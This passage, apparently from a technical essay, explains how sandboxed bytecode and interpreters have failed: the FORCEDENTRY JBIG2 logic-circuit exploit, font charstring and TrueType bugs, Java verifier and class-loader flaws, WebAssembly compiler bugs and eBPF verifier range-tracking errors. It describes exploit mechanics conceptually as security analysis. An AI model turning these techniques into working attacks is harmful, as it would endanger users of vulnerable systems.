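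The bug was in how the decoder counted the symbols that a command referred to. It stored the total in 32 bits, so a total above about four billion wrapped around to a small number. The decoder then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The attackers had arranged memory so that this overwrote the recorded height of the page. The decoder uses the height to check that drawing commands stay on the page, so it then accepted commands for positions far outside the page.

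Pixels are bits in memory. Once the page had no effective boundary, a command that combined two pixels could combine any two bits within reach, which made it a logic gate. XOR with 1 reverses a bit. AND followed by that reversal gives NAND, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. To add two bits a and b and a carry c from the previous column, a circuit computes

```
sum   = a XOR b XOR c
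carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))
```

a XOR b occurs twice but only has to be computed once, so each bit position takes five operations. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes 320 operations, not counting those that copy intermediate results.

The attackers needed arithmetic because they did not know where things were in the phone's memory. An attacker who exploits a web browser can calculate addresses in JavaScript, but an image decoder does not run scripts, and the attackers could not adjust the file after sending it. They used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. It searched memory, calculated addresses and started the next stage of the attack, which broke out of the restricted process that handled the image.

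This computer is a large but finite circuit, so Beer and Groß go too far in describing it as equivalent to JavaScript in what it can compute. The decoder reads the commands once, from beginning to end, so the attackers had to write out every repetition of a loop. Each addition takes 320 operations, so 70,000 commands would be enough for roughly 200 additions. The circuit could write to memory, so it might in principle have created a loop by changing the decoder's position in the file, as Cobbler's relocation entries do with the Linux loader, but the attack didn't need one.

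Even a harmless JBIG2 file can use logical operations to combine pixels on the page and produce a picture. The overflow made these operations dangerous by extending them to the rest of memory.

A memory error in an image decoder doesn't always lead to this kind of machine. In 2023 NSO customers used another exploit, BLASTPASS, which hid its attack in a WebP image. A Google Project Zero researcher first suspected that it used a more elaborate version of the JBIG2 computer and wrote a WebP parser to look for it, but the suspicion was completely wrong (*An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, 2025).

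### Old instructions in font interpreters

A font interpreter already has an instruction set, so an attacker doesn't have to build one from drawing commands. In 2015 Jurczyk, also at Project Zero, published an example based on a forgotten feature. Adobe's Multiple Master fonts, introduced in 1991, contain several designs of each letter, such as a light one and a bold one, and let software calculate the weights in between. In 1998 Adobe added an instruction for this, called `blend`, to the specification of the newer charstrings. It removed the instruction less than two years later because hardly anyone made such fonts, but the interpreter still supported it.

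If a font has k designs, `blend` takes k × n numbers from the stack and puts back n, so the stack shrinks by n × (k − 1) entries. The programmers checked that the stack contained enough numbers and had enough room for the results, but they did not consider a negative n. With two designs and an n of −100, the top of the stack moves forward 100 entries, beyond the end of the 48-entry array. Before each later instruction, the interpreter checked only that the top of the stack was not below the start of the array.

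This array was on the processor's call stack, which also contains return addresses. After the faulty `blend`, a font's ordinary instructions for adding and moving numbers worked on those addresses. A malicious font could read one address, calculate others from it and assemble a return-oriented program while the software was drawing a letter. Address randomization did not prevent this, because the font could calculate the real addresses before using them.

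Adobe Reader and the 32-bit Windows kernel both contained this code, because Microsoft had included Adobe's font driver in Windows since 2000. Jurczyk demonstrated a single PDF that took over Reader and then used the same bug in the kernel to escape from Reader's sandbox. 64-bit Windows happened to be immune to this bug, because a conversion between number types turned a negative n into a huge positive one, which failed a check. Jurczyk used a different charstring bug to attack it.

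Jurczyk's manual audit of the interpreter found eight vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel (Jurczyk, 2016). He then tested font code automatically with mutated files, but in 2020 attackers were exploiting another flaw in the same driver. According to Google Project Zero's *CVE-2020-1020*, researchers had tested the charstring interpreter relatively well by then, but this bug was in the code that reads a font's textual PostScript data. Adobe had fixed it several years earlier in its own copy of the font engine.

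TrueType also had a forgotten instruction. In 2023 researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that attackers had infected several of their colleagues' iPhones through invisible messages. Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* lists four previously unknown vulnerabilities in the attack, which worked on iOS versions up to 16.2. The first was in ADJUST, an undocumented instruction that only Apple's font software supported. The malicious font arrived in a PDF attachment. Suiche, citing leaked source code, dates the instruction to 1991 and says it was originally meant to support Kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese writing.

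Kaspersky's researchers reported that Apple had removed the instruction. GCVE's *CVE-2023-41990* (2023) is vaguer, attributing the fix to "improved handling of caches". The researchers did not publish the malicious font, so Objective by the Sea's *Triangulating TrueType Fonts On macOS* (2024) reconstructed the flaw from descriptions.

Suiche tried to detect the attack instead, by searching fonts for the two byte values that stand for ADJUST. A plain search would raise many false alarms, because the same values also occur as ordinary data. His program looks only at the places where fonts keep instructions, and it skips the numbers that some instructions place on the stack. However, it doesn't follow jumps, so it can miss an instruction that the interpreter would reach by jumping into the middle of those numbers.

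### A language model in a font

Some font developers want fonts to have more computing power. Esfahbod argues that OpenType's rules can't fully support the most complex writing systems and proposes fonts that contain WebAssembly, a compact bytecode that browsers also run. HarfBuzz 8.0 added experimental support for such fonts in 2023. The font supplies a function that receives a string of characters and returns glyphs and their positions.

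In 2024 Søren Fuglede Jørgensen used this feature to make a font that contains a language model and the code to run it. The model has about 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Willison's *llama.ttf* describes a demonstration in which Jørgensen types "Once upon a time" and then dozens of exclamation marks, which the font displays as the continuation of a story. When he copies the text out of the editor, the exclamation marks are still there, because the font changes only how they are displayed.

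HarfBuzz's developers designed this feature to run programs, but limited what those programs can do. HarfBuzz's *The web assembly shaper* states that font code can choose and position glyphs but can't alter their outlines or where lines break. The functions it can call don't give it access to files or the network. Font code can still mislead readers by displaying a sentence that a search of the underlying text wouldn't find. Ordinary substitution rules can also disguise text, but a font with a general-purpose program can generate new text as the user types.

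Most users can't run this font because, as fuglede explains in *llama.ttf*, it requires a copy of HarfBuzz built with WebAssembly support turned on.

### Safer font code and fewer formats

Browser developers have begun to replace the code that made these memory errors possible. In early 2025 Google replaced FreeType, a font library written in C, with skrifa for web fonts in Chrome on Linux, Android and ChromeOS. Skrifa is written in Rust, which normally checks array accesses and stops any that are out of range. A mistake like the one in `blend` would therefore usually cause an error or a crash instead of giving the font control of neighbouring memory.

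Shaping is a separate step, and its move to Rust has been slower. The HarfBuzz project was still improving a Rust version of its shaper in 2026 and labeled it experimental in its release notes. Rewriting the code in Rust doesn't change the font formats. Skrifa still has to run TrueType's hinting programs to draw the same letters, and a Rust shaper has to apply the same substitution rules, so both need limits on how long they spend processing a font.

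Apple has reduced the number of file formats that a stranger can use to attack a device. It fixed the JBIG2 bug in September 2021. In iOS 15, released a week later, it moved the decoding of GIFs in messages into BlastDoor, a sandbox for untrusted messages. In October it restricted the image formats that the old process would accept on iOS 14. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced in 2022 for people who expect targeted attacks, blocks most types of message attachment other than images, video and audio, as well as some web fonts. These restrictions have to be based on a file's contents rather than its extension, because the PDF in FORCEDENTRY had a name ending in .gif.

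## Bytecode checked by types: Java and WebAssembly

Adobe's font interpreter checked its stack while a font's program was running, and one missing check let an attacker take over the computer. Java does most checks of this kind before a program starts. Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995 and promoted it for applets, small programs that a web page could send to a visitor's browser as bytecode for a virtual machine. Java bytecode is Turing-complete by design. Its verifier limits which operations an applet can apply to which values, but not what the applet can compute.

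### Typing the stack

The Java virtual machine keeps temporary values on a stack and longer-lived ones in numbered registers. Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* describes the verifier as an interpreter that runs a program on types instead of values. Where the real machine would push the number 7, the verifier pushes the type "int".

Suppose a method receives a whole number n in register 0 and may keep up to two values on the stack. These five instructions return −(n + 1):

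| Instruction | What it does | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `iload_0` | Pushes register 0 | int |
| `iconst_1` | Pushes the number 1 | int, int |
| `iadd` | Replaces two ints with their sum | int |
| `ineg` | Replaces an int with its negative | int |
| `ireturn` | Returns an int | The method ends |

A rule fits at every step, so the verifier accepts the method. It would reject the method if `ineg` were replaced with `getfield Account.balance`, which reads a field of an Account object. This instruction needs a reference to an Account on top of the stack, but the top entry is an int, so no rule fits. The verifier would reject the method before any of it ran. A machine without this check would use n + 1 as a memory address, and the applet's author could read other parts of memory by choosing n.

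The verifier also rejects methods that pop from an empty stack, jump into the middle of an instruction or read a register before writing to it. A virtual machine could check for these errors at every step instead, but it would run much more slowly. Some checks, such as whether an array index is in range, still happen at run time because they depend on values.

When two paths through a method join, the verifier looks for types that fit both. If one branch puts an object of class D into register 0, the other puts an object of class E there, and both classes extend C, the verifier treats the register as type C from then on. If one branch leaves an int in the register and the other an object, the verifier marks the register as unusable and rejects any later instruction that reads it. If the paths arrive with stacks of different heights, it rejects the whole method.

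A loop jumps back to code that the verifier has already examined, so one pass may not be enough. The verifier re-examines every instruction whose incoming types have changed, until no types change. The process always ends, because each change makes a type more general and a type can become more general only finitely many times. Leroy reports that examining each instruction twice is usually enough.

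The verifier can always give an answer, despite Rice's theorem, because it ignores most values and assumes that either branch of a conditional may run. It therefore rejects a harmless method that misuses an int in a branch that never runs.

### Two classes with one name

Early verifiers had gaps. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) described one involving class loaders, the objects that find a class's code when given its name. An applet with its own class loader could decide which code each class name referred to, so Java prohibited applets from creating one. The `ClassLoader` constructor raised an exception if an applet called it.

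The Java language requires a constructor to begin by calling another constructor from its own class or its parent class, and doesn't let it catch an exception from that call. The bytecode verifier didn't enforce this rule. Dean and colleagues wrote a constructor that called the `ClassLoader` constructor, caught the exception it threw and carried on. `ClassLoader` has no instance variables, and its one-time setup had run before the first applet started, so the applet had a working class loader.

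With this loader, an attacker could give two classes, A and B, different versions of a third class, C. A creates a C object and passes it to B. According to Securing Java, a book by Gary McGraw and Edward Felten, the verifier allowed this because both sides used the name "C". If A's version has an int where B's has a reference, B can use a number as a pointer, which the check on `getfield` was supposed to prevent. Dean and colleagues could change private variables throughout the system, including those of the component that controlled access to files and the network.

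The verifier should not have accepted the constructor. The confusion over C came from a flaw in how Java linked classes, because the same name could refer to different classes. Dean found another linking error in Netscape's browser, Navigator 3.0 beta 5. A bytecode file could use one of the names that Java reserves for array types. Loading the file produced an error, but the virtual machine recorded the name anyway and then treated an ordinary object as an array. Netscape fixed this in the next beta. *Securing Java* describes a later attack that combined three flaws and says that the class loader design was still not right after several revisions.

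Vijay Saraswat's *Java is not type-safe* (1997) showed that the problem with names could occur without the faulty constructor. In Java 1.2, Sun's engineers made the virtual machine record which loaders share a class name and stop them from using it for different classes.

Dean and colleagues compared Java with an earlier attempt to define a secure subset of Fortran. The subset's designers had overlooked the consequences of one construct, the assigned GOTO, which jumps to a position stored in a variable, and this oversight broke the whole system.

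### Formal models and stack maps

In 1996 nobody could prove Java's verifier correct, because Java had no formal description of its type system. Researchers later supplied several. The central theorem is that if the verifier can execute an instruction on some types, the real machine can execute it on any values of those types without a type error, and the results have the types the verifier predicted. Leroy lists several proofs of this theorem, some checked by computer.

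These proofs concern models of the virtual machine, often with only part of its instruction set, not the code that Sun shipped. Programmers wrote real verifiers from the official description in English. Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, warned that shortcomings in that description could lead them to build verifiers that accept unsafe programs or reject legal ones.

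Researchers changed the method for smart cards because a typical card in Leroy's survey had one or two kilobytes of working memory, too little to store types for every point where paths join. Eva and Kristoffer Rose, inspired by proof-carrying code, proposed that the compiler work out these types and send them with the program. The card then only has to check the supplied types in a single pass. An attacker gains nothing by sending false types, because they fail the check. In *Verified Lightweight Bytecode Verification*, Klein and Nipkow (2001) used a proof assistant to prove a variant of this method sound and complete. The drawback is that the types take up about half as much space as the code they describe.

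Sun adopted the idea for desktop Java. Since version 50 of the class file format, which came with Java 6, compilers have added a table called a stack map that gives the types at every branch target and at the start of every exception handler. If a version 50 file failed the new check, the virtual machine could fall back on the old one. OpenJDK (2022), the project that develops Java's reference implementation, proposed ending this fallback in one corner case, where the stack map contains an invalid entry for an uninitialized object.

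Class files from version 51 on may no longer contain the instructions `jsr` and `ret`, according to Oracle's *Chapter 4. The class File Format*. Compilers had used them for short subroutines within a method, which could be called from several places with different types in the registers. Verifiers that merged those types could reject valid programs, so they had to analyze a subroutine separately for each caller. Java's designers simplified the check by banning the instructions.

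The same chapter has a rule against the Princeton constructor. If a handler in a constructor catches an exception while the new object is still uninitialized, the handler must throw an exception or loop forever, so it can't return the object. OpenJDK (2025) goes further in a draft revised in July 2026. A programmer can mark fields that the constructor must fill before it calls the parent's constructor, and the stack map lists the ones still empty. The verifier can then guarantee that no code reads such a field before it is filled. In 1996 Dean and colleagues criticized Java for letting methods run on partly initialized objects.

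### Attacks that obey the type rules

An applet can also do harm without breaking any type rule. Early browsers let an applet connect only to the server it came from. To enforce this, Java's library looked up all the network addresses of that server and of the name the applet wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address.

An attacker who runs the name server for attacker.com can make it return two addresses for one name, one for the applet's own server and one for a machine inside the victim's company. The lists then overlap, and the applet can connect to the internal machine from behind the company's firewall. Dean and colleagues used this to run commands through an old flaw in a mail program. Every instruction in such an applet is correctly typed. The mistake was to allow the connection based on information the attacker supplied.

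In his 2003 survey, Leroy wrote that most known applet attacks exploited the library without breaking type safety. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, by Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, later traced 87 public exploits to nine weaknesses, including confused deputies (trusted code that misuses its permissions on someone else's behalf) and applets' access to classes meant only for the system.

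In August 2012, criminals combined these two weaknesses in an attack on Java 7 known as CVE-2012-4681. An applet used a library class to look up a system class by name. Because the request appeared to come from trusted code, Java supplied the class. The applet then used one of the system class's methods to open private fields and give itself full permissions.

The Security Manager was meant to stop such applets. Before opening a file or connection, library code called it to check that all the code that had led to the request had permission. This design is weak because access is the default, so the operation goes ahead if a library programmer forgets the check. Java 1.0's library had only eight packages, so checking everywhere was feasible. By 2024, over 1,000 methods had to check permissions and over 1,200 had to raise their own permissions (Mullan and Buckley, 2024, *JEP 486*).

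OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, after browsers had stopped running applets and few server programs had adopted it. Java 24 disabled it in March 2025. For untrusted Java code, Mullan and Buckley recommend isolating the whole process with containers, virtual machines or the operating system. The verifier remains because the Java virtual machine still relies on correct types to keep its memory intact.

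### WebAssembly's blocks

WebAssembly, the bytecode in HarfBuzz's experimental fonts, has run in all major browsers since 2017. Its designers left out arbitrary jumps. A function consists of nested blocks, and a branch can go only to the end of an enclosing block or, if that block is a loop, to the loop's start. Each block declares the types of the values it takes from the stack and of those it leaves there.

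WebAssembly's verifier, called the validator, compares the stack at each branch with the types declared for the target. It doesn't merge types or recheck earlier code, so it needs one pass, and its running time is proportional to the length of the program. The declarations serve the same purpose as Java's stack maps, but they are part of the language's syntax instead of a table added later. Instructions after an unconditional branch can never run, so the validator lets them take whatever types they need from the stack.

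WebAssembly also had a formal definition from the start, though its designers had written the soundness proof by hand. In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018), Conrad Watt translated the definition into the proof assistant Isabelle and tried to prove that a validated program never gets stuck on a type error. He found several mistakes in the draft, some of which made the type system unsound, and the designers corrected them before he completed the proof. He also wrote a validator and an interpreter and proved them correct. Developers can test their own engines by comparing their results with his on random programs.

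The theorem promises less than its Java counterpart, because the original version of WebAssembly has only four types: whole numbers and floating-point numbers, each with 32 or 64 bits. An address is just a whole number. The method that Java's verifier rejected therefore has a valid equivalent:

```
local.get 0
i32.const 1
i32.add
i32.load
return
```

This function reads memory at address n + 1. Addresses count from the start of the module's linear memory, a single array of bytes, and the engine stops the program if it tries to access an address outside that array. The engine stores return addresses and simple local variables elsewhere, so writes to the array can't change them.

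### Memory errors inside the sandbox

When a compiler translates C to WebAssembly, it puts arrays, and any variable whose address the program uses, on a second stack inside linear memory. Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel showed in *Everything Old is New Again* (2020) that an overflowing array can overwrite other functions' variables and the heap. It can even change text that the C program declares as constant, because linear memory has no read-only areas. Ordinary machine code often has better protection against such overwrites.

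In one demonstration, a web page used an image converter with a known overflow. A crafted image overwrote a piece of constant text that the converter later inserted into the page, and the attacker's script then ran in the visitor's browser. The attack changed what the module passed to a function that the page had made available, without reaching memory outside the module.

An attacker can also overwrite the number that a program uses to select a function from a table. WebAssembly checks that the selected function takes and returns the expected types, but many functions share the same types. If the module imports a function that runs commands and has a matching type, the attacker can call it.

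Under Dullien's definitions, the C program is then in a weird state while the WebAssembly machine is in a sane one. Validation protects the host from the module, but malicious input can still exploit bugs in the module.

### Errors in the validator and the compiler

Newer versions of WebAssembly have richer types, which create more opportunities for validation errors. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2024, Manfred Paul broke into Chrome through a flaw in the type checking of its engine, V8 (CVE-2024-2887). V8 numbered a module's types and reserved the numbers above one million for built-in types. It did not apply this limit properly when a module declared its types in groups, so an attacker's type could get a built-in type's number, and V8 accepted conversions that should have failed. Netscape's 1996 error with array names similarly let an untrusted class take a reserved identity.

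Engines usually compile a validated module to machine code, and a mistake at this stage can make the module unsafe even if validation was correct. Wasmtime, an engine that the non-profit Bytecode Alliance maintains for use outside browsers, compiles modules with Cranelift. In March 2023 its developers fixed an error in how Cranelift calculated addresses on x86 processors (CVE-2023-26489). WebAssembly calculates 32-bit addresses modulo 2^32. If a program multiplies an index of 2^30 by 8, the result is 2^33, which wraps around to 0. To save an instruction, Cranelift left the multiplication to the processor's address hardware, which works with 64 bits and does not wrap at 2^32. The program then accessed an address 8 GiB past the start of its memory. Wasmtime reserved only 6 GiB for each memory by default, so the access could reach another module's data.

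A related bug in 2026 involved 64-bit memories, which are too large for the engine to reserve every possible address, so the compiled program has to compare each address with the size of the memory before using it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), Cranelift's code for 64-bit ARM processors could calculate the address twice with different results. The program checked one result and loaded from the other, so a module could pass the check and still read outside its memory.

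Wasmtime's developers rated this bug critical, but it affected few hosts. Julia's *Wasmtime* notes that hosts were safe if they used Wasmtime's Spectre protections, which are on by default. These protections make the loaded address depend on the result of the check, which probably prevented the faulty translation.

### What proofs and language models found

The ARM bug was found during a three-week search with large language models. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), AI agents examined the code and tried to confirm each suspected bug with a working test. They found 11 security flaws, nearly three times as many as the project had disclosed in all of 2025. The two critical flaws were the ARM bug and an escape through Winch, a newer compiler that translates faster but optimizes less. A user found a twelfth, minor flaw during ordinary work.

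Six of the 11 flaws were in the two compilers, and three were in host code that converts text passed between modules. One of these three arose when the host asked a module to allocate space for a string and mishandled the address the module returned. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026041013* (2026) describes this flaw as an out-of-bounds write. By default, it usually crashed the process. Wasmtime's developers had written individual tests for valid and invalid strings, but their fuzzing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, covered only valid ones. The Bytecode Alliance admits that fuzzing with invalid strings might have found all three flaws.

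Researchers had already verified the part of Cranelift that contained the ARM bug. This part uses rules to replace Cranelift's internal instructions with those of a processor. In 2024, Alexa VanHattum and colleagues presented Crocus, a tool that turns each rule into a logical formula. An automated solver then looks for an input on which the original and replacement instructions give different results. Crocus reproduced the 2023 address bug and found two new bugs.

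The ARM bug entered Cranelift later, in Wasmtime 32, and nobody had updated the formal model to match. When the developers updated it after the search, the solver reported the same bug. The Bytecode Alliance's list of security practices describes Cranelift as formally verified. This is too broad, because the proofs cover only its translation rules, and in this case an outdated version of them. The developers now plan to verify every change to those rules.

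The two methods provide different kinds of evidence. When a solver finds no counterexample, it has checked every input to a rule, to the extent that its model is accurate. The AI agents could examine code that nobody had modeled, including the text conversion. They found nothing new after the second week, but they may only have reached the limits of their prompts.

Another option is to verify more of the compiler. In 2022 Jay Bosamiya, Wen Shih Lim and Bryan Parno presented vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox. VeriWasm, which Evan Johnson and colleagues published in 2021, checks the compiled machine code instead, so a host can reject unsafe output without trusting the compiler.

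### The limits of a type guarantee

A program accepted by a sound type system never applies an operation to the wrong type of value, provided the machine runs it exactly as specified. In Java, this protects every object and private field. In WebAssembly, it protects the engine's own data and, together with run-time checks on addresses, everything outside the module's memory. The guarantee no longer holds if the compiler produces code that departs from the specification, as Cranelift did.

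Validation also doesn't limit what a host function does with correctly typed arguments. If a function takes a file name as a string and deletes that file, any string passes the type check. Whoever writes the host therefore decides how much harm a validated module can do. A WebAssembly module with no imported functions can only compute, change its own memory and return results, while one that can run commands can do any harm those commands can do.

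A well-typed program may also run forever. Dean and colleagues gave a two-line applet that locked the status line of Sun's HotJava browser and never released it, so the browser could load no more pages. Sun considered such attacks a low priority. In 2003 Leroy still listed limits on memory and running time as a largely open problem for bytecode verification. Wasmtime can limit running time by metering execution against a budget called fuel. A browser can also stop a page that takes too long, but an operating system kernel can't always interrupt its own code safely.

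## Bytecode checked by range analysis: eBPF in the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the whole machine. They write these programs in eBPF, a bytecode that grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter, an older language for selecting network packets. The kernel checks each program, compiles it to machine code and attaches it to a hook, such as the arrival of a packet or the start of a system call. The program then runs whenever the kernel reaches that hook. Companies use eBPF to direct network traffic, measure performance and detect intrusions.

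A faulty program can do more harm in the kernel than in a browser. If it never finishes, the kernel may be unable to stop it safely, because the program may be halfway through a change that other parts of the kernel depend on. If it writes to the wrong address, it can change any user's permissions. WebAssembly engines check many addresses while a module runs. Linux's verifier instead tries to prove beforehand that every address will be within bounds, and the compiled program usually contains no further checks. An error in that proof can therefore expose the rest of the kernel's memory.

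### Following the paths

An eBPF program has eleven 64-bit registers and a small stack. The verifier simulates the program from its first instruction and records what it can establish about each register and stack slot, including its type, as in Java. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* lists separate types for stack pointers, packet pointers and plain numbers, and a program can't use a plain number as an address. At a conditional jump, the verifier follows both branches unless its records already determine which one the program will take.

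A comparison can also make a later access safe. To read bytes 12 and 13 of a packet, a program first compares the address 14 bytes past the packet's start with the address of the packet's end. On the branch where the packet is long enough, the verifier records that the program may read the packet's first 14 bytes. Without the comparison, the verifier rejects the program.

Early versions of the verifier rejected every loop. Since Linux 5.3, released in 2019, it has accepted a loop if it can simulate every iteration. To keep the simulation from running too long, the verifier limits the number of instructions it will process. Linux 5.2 raised this limit to a million for privileged users, and an instruction counts again each time the verifier reaches it. The verifier rejects a program that exceeds the limit, even if the program is certain to finish.

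Programs can also call certain kernel functions. The verifier checks only the arguments to these calls, as WebAssembly validation does for calls to functions that a host offers to a module.

### Ranges and known bits

The eBPF verifier uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, because it can't simulate the program separately for each of the 2^64 values a register may contain. Java's verifier does this with types, but the eBPF verifier also needs descriptions of numbers to check addresses.

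Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2021), in *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers*, give the example of the set {2, 4, 5}, which a verifier might describe as the range from 2 to 5. The range also includes 3. Such extra values may make the verifier reject a safe program, but omitting a possible value may make it accept an unsafe one. If γ(a) is the set of values that a description a covers, an operation g on descriptions is a sound version of an operation f on numbers when, for every a,

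```
f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a))
```

When a program adds two numbers, the verifier adds their minimums and their maximums, so adding 10 to a number between 2 and 6 gives a range of 12 to 16. The verifier also uses comparisons to narrow a range. If the program checks whether a number is greater than 8, the minimum becomes 9 on the branch where it is, and the maximum becomes 8 on the branch where it isn't.

The verifier keeps four ranges for each register. Two cover all 64 bits, read as an unsigned or a signed number, and two do the same for the lower 32 bits. It also keeps a tristate number, or tnum, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x), so 01x0 stands for 4 or 6. A tnum can express that a number is a multiple of 8, which a range cannot. After each operation, the verifier uses the ranges and the tnum to narrow one another. For example, a range of 2 to 6 together with the tnum 01x0 becomes 4 to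 6.

Arithmetic on tnums is hard because a carry can spread uncertainty from one bit to others. If a register contains only ones and the program adds a number that may be 0 or 1, the result is either all ones or all zeros, so a single unknown bit in the input makes every bit of the result unknown.

### Skipping equivalent states

A program with 30 independent conditions can have more than a billion paths. The verifier avoids following most of them by pruning. When it reaches an instruction again, it compares the current state with states from which it has already found the rest of the program safe. If an earlier state covers every possibility in the current one, the verifier skips the rest of the path. For example, if the program is safe from that point on with an index between 0 and 63, it is also safe with an index between 10 and 20. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Making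 Sense of State Pruning*, developers added pruning on 29 September 2014, three days after the core of the verifier.

Later versions skip more. Since Linux 4.14 the verifier has ignored registers that the rest of the program never reads. Since 5.3 it has also ignored the ranges of numbers whose exact values don't matter for safety. When a number affects an address, the verifier goes back through earlier instructions, marks the registers that the number depends on as "precise", and compares ranges only for those registers. A comment in the Yocto Project's copy of the kernel source records the assumption that the other ranges don't affect safety.

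### When 1 AND 2 went wrong

CVE-2021-3490 began with a small error in the 32-bit ranges. The patch that fixed it, *bpf: Fix alu32 const subreg bound tracking on bitwise operations* (Borkmann, 2021), gives an example with AND, which keeps a bit only if it is 1 in both inputs. The lower half of one register is 1, and its upper half is unknown. The other register is fully known, and its lower half is 2. In binary, 01 AND 10 is 00, so the lower half of the result is 0.

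The verifier updates 32-bit and 64-bit ranges in separate functions. Because both lower halves were known, the 32-bit function left the range alone and relied on the 64-bit function to record the exact result. But the 64-bit function did so only when both registers were known in full, so the old range of 1 to 1 remained. The verifier then combined this range with the tnum, which correctly gave 0, by keeping the larger minimum and the smaller maximum. This produced a range with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 0.

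No number fits that range, but the verifier went on calculating with it. Suppose the program adds a number n that the verifier can only narrow down to 0 or 1, and that n is 0 when the program runs:

| Operation | Verifier's range | Value at run time |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 AND 2 | 1 to 0 | 0 |
| B = A + n | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| C = 1 − B | 0 to 0 | 1 |
| Offset = C × 4,096 | 0 to 0 | 4,096 |

An offset of 0 is inside any buffer, so the verifier would accept an access there. At run time, the program would access memory 4,096 bytes past the start of a buffer that might be only 64 bytes long. Every calculation after the first line follows the ordinary rules for ranges, but the contradiction in that line is enough to make the conclusion false.

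NVD's *CVE-2021-3490* traces the AND error to Linux 5.7, which introduced explicit tracking of 32-bit ranges. An earlier attempt to get more information from 32-bit operations had also introduced a flaw. After a new version of the LLVM compiler produced more 32-bit instructions, some of the kernel's own test programs no longer passed the verifier. Starovoitov records in *Merge branch 'jmp32-reg-bounds'* that the tests passed after a change that let the verifier learn more from 32-bit comparisons. That change was unsound, and Manfred Paul, who later found the type error in Chrome's WebAssembly engine, demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own, as Beattie (2020) reports in *CVE-2020-8835*.

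In CVE-2020-8835, the verifier wrongly calculated the range of a register's lower 32 bits by taking the register's smallest and largest possible 64-bit values and keeping only the lower half of each. If a register may contain anything from 0 to 2^32, both ends have a lower half of 0. The verifier concluded that the lower half was always 0, though the register could contain 5. Horn described this case in a patch that replaces the calculation.

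Users press for such changes because they notice when the verifier rejects a program, whereas an unsound rule causes no trouble until someone looks for it. A compiler update or a harmless rewrite can make the verifier reject a program it used to accept. Each fix adds code that the kernel has to trust.

### A path the verifier should not have skipped

CVE-2023-2163 was an error in pruning. Wiz's *CVE-2023-2163* attributes it to the verifier failing to mark registers as precise. Suppose a table has 8 entries, and a program sets a limit n to 8 on one branch and to 1,000 on another. After the branches meet, the program takes an arbitrary number i from a packet and reads entry i of the table if i is less than n.

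The verifier first follows the branch where n is 8 and finds the read safe. Since i determines the address, the verifier marks i as precise. It should also mark n, because only the comparison with n limits i. If it doesn't, the two states at the meeting point differ only in n's range, which the verifier ignores, so it skips the branch where n is 1,000 without checking that i stays below 8 there. Every range in this example is correct, so a proof about the verifier's arithmetic would not have revealed the bug.

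Google (2023) found the bug with Buzzer, a fuzzer that generates about 35,000 eBPF programs a minute. When the verifier accepts a program, Buzzer runs it in a live kernel and uses extra code to detect errors in its behaviour.

### Proofs about the verifier's arithmetic

Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues checked the tnum operations by using an automated solver to search for inputs that violate the soundness condition. The solver proved that none exist for 64-bit addition, subtraction and bitwise operations, but it could handle multiplication only up to 8 bits. They also proved by hand that addition and subtraction are sound at every width, and optimal, meaning that no sound operation on tnums gives a more precise result. They couldn't find a general proof for the kernel's multiplication, so they designed a new method that they could prove sound. It ran 33% faster on average, and kernel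 developers adopted it. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) refines multiplication further, with proofs in the proof assistant Rocq.

In 2023 the same research group presented Agni, which also covers the ranges. It automatically translates the verifier's C code into formulas, so developers can repeat the proof when the code changes. If the proof fails, Agni tries to construct an eBPF program that demonstrates the error. In *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel*, Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues describe four years of this work, including repairs to operations that were unsound on their own, even where the rest of the verifier happened to compensate. Agni is now part of the verifier's routine automated testing.

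*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) examines a problem that Agni's proofs did not rule out. Suppose a register has a range of 0 to 15, but its tnum shows that it is exactly 15. A test for whether it is at most 10 must fail. An older version of the verifier used only the range, so it followed the impossible branch and cut the range to 0 to 10. Combining this with the tnum gave a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. Agni's condition requires the result to include every value that can occur on the branch, which holds automatically here because no value can occur.

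The inverted range in CVE-2021-3490 was dangerous because it arose on a path that could run. An inverted range on an impossible path doesn't make an accepted program unsafe, but it can cause the verifier to reject a safe program or use some of its limited analysis steps on code that never runs. In one outage, Cilium, which enforces network rules between containers, couldn't load valid programs after a reboot, and a whole cluster lost its connections.

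Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte wrote a function to recognize impossible branches. It finds the next number above a given one that fits a tnum. The tnum x10x stands for 4, 5, 12 and 13. For a range of 7 to 9, the function checks 7, which doesn't fit, and then jumps to 12, which is too large. The range and the tnum have no number in common, so the verifier can drop the branch. Linux has adopted the function. The complete check, which compares all five descriptions, added 1.48% to verification time on average.

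These proofs still cover only part of the verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) calls the soundness of the whole verifier an open problem, which is harder because the verifier has many features and its code changes a lot with every kernel release.

### Testing for silent errors

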